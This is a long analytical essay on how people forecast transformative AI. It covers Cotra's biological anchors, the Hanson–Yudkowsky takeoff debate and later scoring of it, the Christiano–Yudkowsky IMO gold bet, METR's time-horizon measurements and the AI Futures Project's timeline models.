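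Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the specific criticisms of the report he has heard but still finds its method useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that if even a very wasteful approach would become affordable this century, then transformative AI is likely this century, because people will probably find a cheaper way. Cotra's text supports this reading. She called the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" that leaned towards caution, and thought it 80% likely that this much computation or less would be enough.

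The report has held up well as an upper bound. In 2020 many people assigned a large probability to dates after 2100, and the report gave them a reason not to. But Cotra also published a median and a probability for every year, and readers used them. A bound of "probably before 2100" would have been little help to someone deciding whether to prepare for 2030 or 2050.

### Was the corrected model fitted to current opinion?

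Alexander writes that Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox put Epoch's numbers into it, which is close to what informed people now expect. If a model from the early 2020s matched current expectations after someone corrected a single measured quantity, that would strongly support the theory behind it.

Crox made two changes to the model, however. Using measured growth rates alone moved its date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³². He based this on his judgment that the best models of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and on Davidson's estimate of the distance from there to 100%. Together, the changes moved the date to late 2028, and after he allowed for a slowdown in spending and research, his average was 2030.

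The first correction came from data, but the second came from a judgement about current AI that Crox admitted was hard to support with evidence. That judgement replaced the threshold Davidson had taken from Cotra's anchors, so the 2030 date is weak evidence about whether brains are a good guide. A fairer test would keep Cotra's thresholds and weights and change only the growth rates. That gives a median in the early 2030s, a forecast that could still be wrong.

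Other people have got very different dates from the same framework. Cotra supplied a spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own values. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, recalls setting each parameter to the value he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030, years before Crox's check. Yudkowsky replied that if the method can give 2030 or 2050 equally well, people are probably starting with an intuition and looking for parameters that fit it. Kokotajlo said that working through the model had changed his intuitions. Both can be true, since people using the framework have to state what they disagree about but can't use it to settle who is right.

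*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. It put their estimates of prices, spending and so on into Cotra's model, which then gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75%. The superforecasters evidently either didn't believe that enough computation would produce transformative AI or doubted Cotra's thresholds, which the exercise had left unchanged.

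Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" keeps Cotra's structure without relying on the brain. It uses similar terms for spending, price and algorithms but takes the threshold from scaling laws. Epoch AI estimates how much training a model would need before its writing became indistinguishable from a person's over a long passage, and treats that as an upper bound on what a transformative task needs. Instead of an assumption about biology, this requires assuming that a system which can imitate the written record of skilled work can also do the work.

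If transformative AI arrives around 2028, effective compute will be near Cotra's short-horizon anchor, which she weighted at 20%. If it arrives in the early 2030s, the medium-horizon anchor will seem very accurate. If growth continues at roughly the recent rate and transformative AI has not arrived by 2040, effective compute will have passed every anchor in her report, and the most likely explanation will be that intelligence requires something other than computation.

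## Two debates in which rival theories made opposing predictions

Yudkowsky's dispute with Cotra over computation came late in a much longer argument. In 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson began debating on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky called this "FOOM" and expected it to take weeks or hours, not years or decades. They debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011 and wrote further pieces up to 2013. The collected debate is about 700 pages long.

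The event they argued about has not happened, so their main question is still open. But each argued from a theory of what intelligence requires, and along the way they made predictions about ordinary AI research. Hanson thought a capable mind is mostly a huge stock of useful content, built up through many small improvements and run on ever cheaper hardware. Yudkowsky thought it is mostly architecture, or basic design. He guessed that about ten deep insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from human level. If so, a small team in a basement might find them, and his organisation, the Singularity Institute, hoped to be that team.

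In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn searched the debate for predictions that could already be checked. For each one, 1a3orn asked whether the following 15 years would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will brain emulation or AI come first? | Emulation, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, slightly |
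| Can AI systems easily share what they know? | Yes, once designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one system help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| How much does computation matter? | A great deal | Much less than algorithms | Hanson |
| How much does human-made content matter? | A great deal | Little, given the right architecture | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |

Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. Readers disputed several of the verdicts, and later events have changed the evidence for some of them.

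### Cyc and brain emulation

Hanson accepted Lenat's conclusion that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge was anywhere near as important as Lenat believed. Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but Yudkowsky thought the test would show that it knew nothing about the real world.

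Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and Hanson conceded in 2011 that it might have too little content or the wrong format. One commenter thought 1a3orn had judged Hanson too leniently. In this commenter's view, Hanson liked Cyc because he expected intelligence to need custom engineering for many separate skills, which implies that a single simple network trained on text should not have worked. If he did believe that, the mistake concerns the core of his theory and should count for much more than one item in six. But Yudkowsky's theory didn't suggest that language models would work either. Another commenter, who thought Yudkowsky had won the debate overall, listed his dismissal of large, simple neural networks among his major mistakes.

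Brain emulation means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running the copy on a computer. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and AI is now far ahead. Yudkowsky deserves little credit for this, because Hanson had only slightly favoured emulation. If Hanson gave AI a 45% chance of coming first, even a rival who was certain of it would have given that outcome only about 2.2 times (1/0.45) the probability Hanson did.

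### Sharing knowledge and improvements

If AI systems can easily copy each other's knowledge and methods, they will tend to improve together, and no single one will get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought copying would be hard. The designs he saw at AI conferences were so different that he could hardly imagine the systems sharing anything. He argued that even two systems with the same design, each seeing an apple for the first time, would store their concepts of it in forms the other couldn't use. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on a standard one. He expected AI to do the same, which would make sharing easier.

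The designs did converge, in that nearly all leading systems are neural networks and most language models are transformers. 1a3orn added that researchers often reuse parts of one network in another, and can merge two image generators by averaging their weights. One commenter would still have given this point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new model from scratch and reuse almost nothing. Others pointed out that averaging works only for networks that shared the early part of their training, which rules out most pairs of large language models.

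Since then, text has become an important way to pass knowledge between models. In January 2025, DeepSeek greatly improved the reasoning of smaller models from Meta and Alibaba by training them on about 800,000 examples, produced largely by its own models. Yudkowsky had a point about how networks store knowledge, but it matters less than he expected because one model can learn from text that another writes.

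Yudkowsky similarly argued that improvements would stay local, because an AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to a system with different code. 1a3orn sided with Hanson on this point, since a better transformer helps with speech, images and language. A commenter doubted that this was what Yudkowsky had meant. Yudkowsky was indeed describing AI systems that modify themselves, while people have made most of the improvements so far. Those improvements have spread quickly. For example, DeepSeek published a way to train a reasoning model four months after OpenAI released o1.

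### Computation and human knowledge

1a3orn thought computation was a more important test than Cyc. Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. He based his view that algorithms matter most partly on evolution. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and he attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when "hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". That fits AlexNet well, which started the deep learning boom by running on graphics chips.

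One commenter objected that researchers in 2008 might eventually have invented transformers if someone had sent them modern chips, but would probably have got quite far with the hardware they had if someone had sent them the research papers instead. Another pointed out that a laptop can run a good language model, so perhaps thinking takes little computation and only the search for the right program takes a lot. But the models that fit on a laptop were much weaker than the best ones, and Yudkowsky's estimate seems to have been about a mind that could also learn. A desktop from 2008, running at 50 billion operations a second, would take about six million years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

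Yudkowsky says AI has needed so much computation because researchers aren't clever enough to manage with less. He may be right, but this explanation makes his estimate almost impossible to refute, because nobody can rule out a cleverer program that would need less.

The evidence on computation is less one-sided than it was in 2023. At the growth rates Crox used, better algorithms account for a little under half of the growth in effective compute, and Kaplan says they account for most of the recent gains in ability. However, those gains came from large organisations with enormous amounts of hardware, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's.

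Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much an AI would need human-made content. Hanson imagined giving some people better-designed brains and leaving them in a forest. He expected the rest of humanity to outcompete them because of everything it had accumulated. Yudkowsky thought a good enough architecture could do without most of this content, and in 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at Go without seeing any human games. Hanson called this very weak evidence because he had always accepted that narrow tools could make quick progress without much content.

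1a3orn leaned towards Hanson, because GPT-4 had learned from a large share of everything people have written, but thought neither man had been clear enough to have won. One commenter sided with Hanson because the most useful systems imitated human experts and mostly didn't produce new knowledge. The proofs of 2026 show that the second part of that reason is out of date, but the models behind them had first learned from human text. Human content has therefore been very important for getting AI started, as Hanson expected, but the need for it looks like less of a barrier to further progress than it did in 2023.

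### Few insights or many

The central disagreement, over how many insights AI needs, is harder to score. Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3 supported his side even more than he had expected, because a simple design turned out to work across many subjects. He remembered arguing during the debate that people can design cars without a part of the brain for designing cars. 1a3orn searched the text for this argument and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky did say that a few insights would be enough, but that doesn't imply a simple design, since rockets also depend on a few basic insights and are very complicated.

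Sam Altman described GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements, which supports Hanson if the debate is about whether progress comes from big ideas or small ones. A commenter replied that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in using much more computation, which would support Hanson on hardware but not on small improvements. Another reader suggested that a prediction may have been more like astrology than forecasting if people still argue about what it meant after the results are in.

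1a3orn also concluded that forecasters should prefer ideas that have already made successful predictions. Hanson's successful predictions came largely from economics and from patterns in how other technologies had developed, while Yudkowsky had relied on ideas that explained human evolution but had not yet predicted anything. Six related judgements by one person are not much evidence for this conclusion, though it fits Hanson's worst mistake, which he made when he adopted Lenat's theory of what a mind needs.

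### Garfinkel's criticism of Yudkowsky's record

By 2022 Yudkowsky thought AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and some people gave this estimate extra weight because it was his. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that they should be more careful about doing so, because Yudkowsky had a history of dramatic and overconfident predictions. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. He also predicted that his own team could build AGI before 2010. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had been overconfident about sudden AI progress too, because the arguments for it in the early 2000s had large gaps.

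One critic compared the nanotechnology example to judging someone by an old school essay, and noted that Yudkowsky had explicitly disowned his opinions from that period. Garfinkel replied that it is very unusual for someone that young to conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation and spend years on the problem. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one.

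Those are good reasons to consider the example relevant, but Garfinkel chose his examples because they came to mind, and he admitted that they were cherry-picked. He gave about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the post. He later agreed that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky. His list shows that Yudkowsky has made some very overconfident predictions, but not how often Yudkowsky makes them.

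Other critics said that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that others avoid such errors by not making big claims. One accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that he is valuable mainly for showing which ideas to take seriously, not for his exact probabilities. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but said that people also need to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%, and that originality is a poor guide to who will get that number right.

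### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

The best way to avoid cherry-picking is for both sides to state their odds in advance. In late 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, tried to get Yudkowsky to do this. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, with a weak version of each ability arriving before a strong one. A supporter stated the principle more exactly, saying that when people work hard to improve some measure and their effort grows steadily, the measure will usually grow steadily too. Exceptions occur where progress depends on crossing a threshold, such as reaching orbit, but they are rare. Yudkowsky expected fairly normal progress until AI reached the core of general intelligence, followed by a sudden leap like the one that separated humans from other apes.

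Yudkowsky and Christiano could each explain past AI progress. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo and GPT-3 should have surprised anyone who trusted smooth trends, and Christiano said neither had surprised him much. They needed new predictions to test their views, but both would mostly extend existing trends to predict the near future, so they expected similar things.

They also wanted to forecast different things. Christiano was willing to forecast revenue, investment and test scores. He guessed, for example, that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that this would grow closer to twofold than tenfold each year. Yudkowsky had little to say about revenue. He wanted to know when surprising new abilities would appear, and thought that nobody could predict this from a smooth graph of perplexity.

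Another difficulty was that Yudkowsky mainly thought the near future was hard to predict. He might give a surprising event a 20% chance when Christiano gave it 5%, but both would still expect it not to happen. Even bets on five independent events with those odds would settle very little. If none of the events happened, the result would favour Christiano by (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4 to one. If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by about two to one.

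Yudkowsky also looked for events that seemed more likely under Christiano's theory than under his own. He suggested the world economy doubling within a four-year period before AI ended the world, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect the $10 trillion model in time either. He was willing to bet on the economy, but Yudkowsky couldn't have won that bet until about when the world ended.

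### A gold medal by 2025

Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found that they disagreed about how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Christiano first thought an AI gold medal was significantly more than five years away, and then gave it less than a 4% chance by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano looked at some recent contests, noticed that four solutions were sometimes enough for gold, and raised his estimate to 8%. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were also at about 8%.

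*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms in February 2022. Yudkowsky would win if an AI won gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, under the human time limits, and had been built before that contest. Silver or bronze would not count. Christiano separately gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem, which under his rule was usually problem 6, but Yudkowsky gave no probability for that. Christiano later clarified on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that an AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language but would get no credit for partial solutions.

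At the 2024 IMO, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they took two to three days. The following July, Luong and Lockhart announced that a version of Gemini had solved five problems within the time limit (*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). The IMO's coordinators gave it 35 points, the threshold for gold. Three former medallists gave an experimental OpenAI model the same score, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Neither model solved problem 6. Christiano confirmed that an AI had won gold.

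Yudkowsky had given this outcome a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so it favours Yudkowsky by two to one, or one bit. Someone who had considered the two equally likely to be right should therefore have raised their probability that Yudkowsky was right to at most 67%. It would take seven independent results of this strength to reach odds of 100 to one. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit.

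The result should probably shift the odds toward Yudkowsky's theory by less than a factor of two, because both men had thought about the question for only a few hours and the result tests their quick guesses more than their theories. One commenter suggested a factor of 1.05. Yudkowsky hadn't predicted a gold medal either, since he was willing to let Christiano treat his estimate as exactly 16%. The medal was a surprise of 2.6 bits for Yudkowsky and 3.6 bits for Christiano.

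The choice of problems also mattered. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the contest usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one. The coach of the US team rated the other five at 25 or below on his difficulty scale, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30. With a more typical set of problems, both companies might have missed gold. The hard problem, Problem 6, was so difficult that failing to solve it revealed little about the limits of AI.

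This result counted against Christiano, who trusted trends, even though it fits one quite well. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, pointed out that AI had moved through a series of mathematics tests whose problems take top humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes, ending with the IMO. Yudkowsky had said during the debate that somebody can always draw a straight line afterwards, once they know which graph to use. Christiano didn't have this trend to go on in 2021, when he wrote that there was almost "no trend to extrapolate" for theorem proving, so he relied on his own sense of how hard the problems were. He had competed in the IMO himself, and later thought that people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field.

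The odds also made a single bet risky for Christiano. Someone who thinks surprises are rare gives them low probabilities, gains a little credit whenever nothing surprising happens, and loses much more when something does. This is fair over many questions, but they bet on only one, which they settled on because Yudkowsky disagreed with Christiano about it unusually strongly.

Christiano had planned to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won gold, because he thought a win would show that progress depended more on engineering effort than on the steady scaling of machine learning. But he had mainly been worried about a specialised theorem prover getting lucky in an easy year. The systems that won were general language models with more reinforcement learning and more computing time per problem, so the result is weaker evidence for a sudden takeoff than he had expected.

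In 2021, Christiano predicted that larger networks, known training methods and simple ways of using extra computation at test time would continuously improve reasoning. Yudkowsky suspected that going beyond GPT-3 might require important changes to its architecture. Christiano has so far been closer to the truth about how reasoning would improve, but he badly underestimated how fast. He expected these methods to produce only "crappy versions" of skills such as theorem proving within five years. Less than four years later, two language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

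## How trend extrapolation works and how it has done

In 2021 Christiano had no trend to extend for theorem proving. Forecasters have had one for software work since March 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a measure called the time horizon. The time horizon has kept growing exponentially since then, as METR's forecast implied, but roughly twice as fast as forecast.

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster chooses a series of measurements, fits a curve to it, extends the curve, and picks a threshold, the value at which some milestone should arrive. The first three steps require little theory of intelligence. Picking the threshold is harder, because the measurements alone don't determine what value the milestone requires.

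### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks that took people from a couple of seconds to eight hours. The contractors earned bonuses for speed or success. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task.

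Models do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

- P is the model's chance of success.
- t is the length of the task for a person.
- H is the 50% time horizon, because P is one half when t equals H.
- b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those figures fit b = 1, which would give it a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

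The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The contractors were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but among tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

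### The 2025 forecast and the models that followed

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. From then until early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, then after m months it will be:

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that METR extended this trend and expected AI to handle month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. A working month is about 167 hours, which is a little over seven doublings from one hour. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2029. But METR's data for 2024 and early 2025 suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to spring 2027.

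The table applies both rates to later models, starting from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measured values for the first three models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks.

| Model | Released | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months | METR's estimate and interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 1.4 hours | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) |
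| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.9 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.9 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 9.5 hours | 12 hours (5.3–66) |

The seven-month rate was too slow in all four cases, and its forecasts are at or below the bottom of METR's very wide intervals. The 3.5-month rate's forecasts fall inside every interval. The four tests are not fully independent, because the models did the same tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon could be anywhere from 32 to 106 minutes.

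In early 2025 it was not obvious which rate to use. The faster one relied on only a few models. METR suggested that it came from companies beginning to train models to act as agents, and warned that this could be a one-time gain. To choose between the rates, a forecaster needed at least a small theory of why progress had sped up. A stronger theory could also mislead forecasters. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls fairly good arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by that August, because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, but GPT-5 fell well short of that.

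Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake in January 2026 and underestimated progress. The long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Three weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

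With METR's newer tasks, the doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Some of that acceleration comes from the choice of tasks, because the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and argues that at least one of three things must be true, though the trend does not show which: models can saturate these benchmarks without becoming AGI, the fast growth will slow significantly in 2026 or 2027, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s.

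### How good the series is

METR's scale may have caused some of the change in slope. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that for AI models, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models made that easier gain between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may be an artefact of the scale. This can't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, when the horizon's doubling time was still under four months.

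The human contractors' task times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizon doubles every four months, that would shift a forecast date by only about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger contractors had done the harder tasks. If they had, the slope could be biased too.

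The more serious problem is that METR ran out of hard tasks, which made its measurements least precise when they had become most important to forecasters. The post *How to game the METR plot* argues that only about 14 tasks determined the 2025 part of the graph. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them, and METR estimated the times for the rest. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

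METR responded in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research have become harder to test. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models are weaker at work that requires judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

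The horizons look far shorter inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the 80% horizons that benchmarks imply with figures from OpenAI's and Google's own work, and finds the benchmark horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam puts OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes.

That is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of office work, but it is weaker evidence that the trend is wrong, partly because bad requests can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If a fifth of the tasks that staff hand to an AI were impossible for anyone, no system could have an 80% horizon of any length. The gap looks smaller at lower reliability. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. Naam's stronger point is that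 OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would predict. If that continues, the trend will overstate how fast the horizon for real work grows, as well as how long it is.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. But its points have no everyday meaning, whereas a time horizon of ten hours refers to something a person can do in ten hours.

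Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the leading score at 161 in August, so at that rate it would have reached about 164 by early November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, around eight months ahead of that trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 a week later.

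This was the second time that extending the old trend would have predicted too slow a rise in the index. The first was in early 2024, when the index began to rise about twice as fast. METR has studied the newer acceleration from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company's models have improved on the index at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

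METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI doing AI research. If so, the slope should keep rising as the models improve. But nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got its boost from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, which would fit the same timing without implying further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations.

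### What a height on the line means

Yudkowsky objects that graphs of perplexity don't show which abilities will appear where, and this objection applies to all of these series. He and Nate Soares repeat it in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book about the dangers of superintelligence, though they accept that extending a steady line by a year or two often works.

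In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are level on the index.

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster needs a theory of what level the trend must reach for AI to have a given capability. "AI 2027", an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, has AI becoming superintelligent during 2027. Part of the supporting model extended the trend in METR's 80% horizon until it was long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland thought this would take a horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

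They were also unsure about the shape of the curve. They gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, n doublings on that curve take 10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The next table uses the model's central values of 15 minutes for the starting horizon and 4.5 months for the first doubling, and counts from April 2025. It leaves out the full model's speedup from AI helping with research.

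| Threshold | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10 | 45 months (January 2029) | 29 months (September 2027) |
| 10 working years | 16 | 73 months (May 2031) | 37 months (May 2028) |

So two people with the same data could make forecasts more than three and a half years apart. The superexponential curve also makes the threshold matter much less, and the reason it does so troubled the model's best-known critic.

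The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, reviewed the model's code in mid-2025. On the superexponential curve, the doublings get so short that infinitely many fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then regardless of the threshold or the starting point. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. Yet the project allowed for no uncertainty in the 10% figure. titotal thought the arguments for this curve were weak, and showed that two curves could fit METR's 11 data points almost equally well even though one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

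titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was going 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's help in those years was between 3% and 30%. Another part of the model appeared to rely on a curve fitted to a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. And a graph that the project had shared widely did not come from the model at all. Lifland agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and changed several things in response, though he continued to disagree about the method.

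These criticisms show that the forecast relied heavily on judgement as well as data, but not that the judgement was bad. By early 2026, METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, though at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph. One year of close agreement can't confirm the superexponential curve, because a constant doubling time of about four months would have fit the growth equally well.

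Forecasters' judgement continued to affect the predicted dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the required time horizon from three years to one and his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Together with new measurements, these changes moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He lowered the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and at four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

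### The coding speed-up model

By August 2026 the project had concluded that nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extend a different quantity, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A factor of 1 means that AI is no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If the speed-up is U now, the excess doubles every d months and the threshold is T, the wait is:

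d × log₂((T − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The speed-up's excess over 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the speed-up would reach the threshold in May 2028. The table shows results for different doubling times and thresholds.

| Doubling time | Threshold 10 | Threshold 20 | Threshold 32 | Threshold 100 |
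|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 11 months | 15 months | 17 months | 23 months |
| 5 months | 16 months | 21 months | 25 months | 33 months |
| 8 months | 25 months | 34 months | 40 months | 53 months |

This is an improvement on the time horizon, because the forecast depends less on the choice of threshold. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median value in the project's full model, adds less than four months. But a threshold of 20 still depends on a theory of how programming gets automated. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and none of the rest, programmers would work 20 times as fast, but the company would still need them. The full model's value of 32 comes from assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across coding tasks, including whether there is a long tail of tasks that AI masters only late.

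The starting value is a bigger problem. One METR study found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With the other values unchanged, a speed-up of 4 today means a wait of 13 months, while 1.04 means 44. Disagreement about the present can look modest and still produce a wide range of dates, because the excess over 1 is 75 times larger for a speed-up of 4 than for 1.04.

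The doubling time has a shaky basis too. According to staff surveys at Anthropic, the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because one of the models was ahead of the usual trend, and Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. People are also not very good at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools, experienced developers took longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

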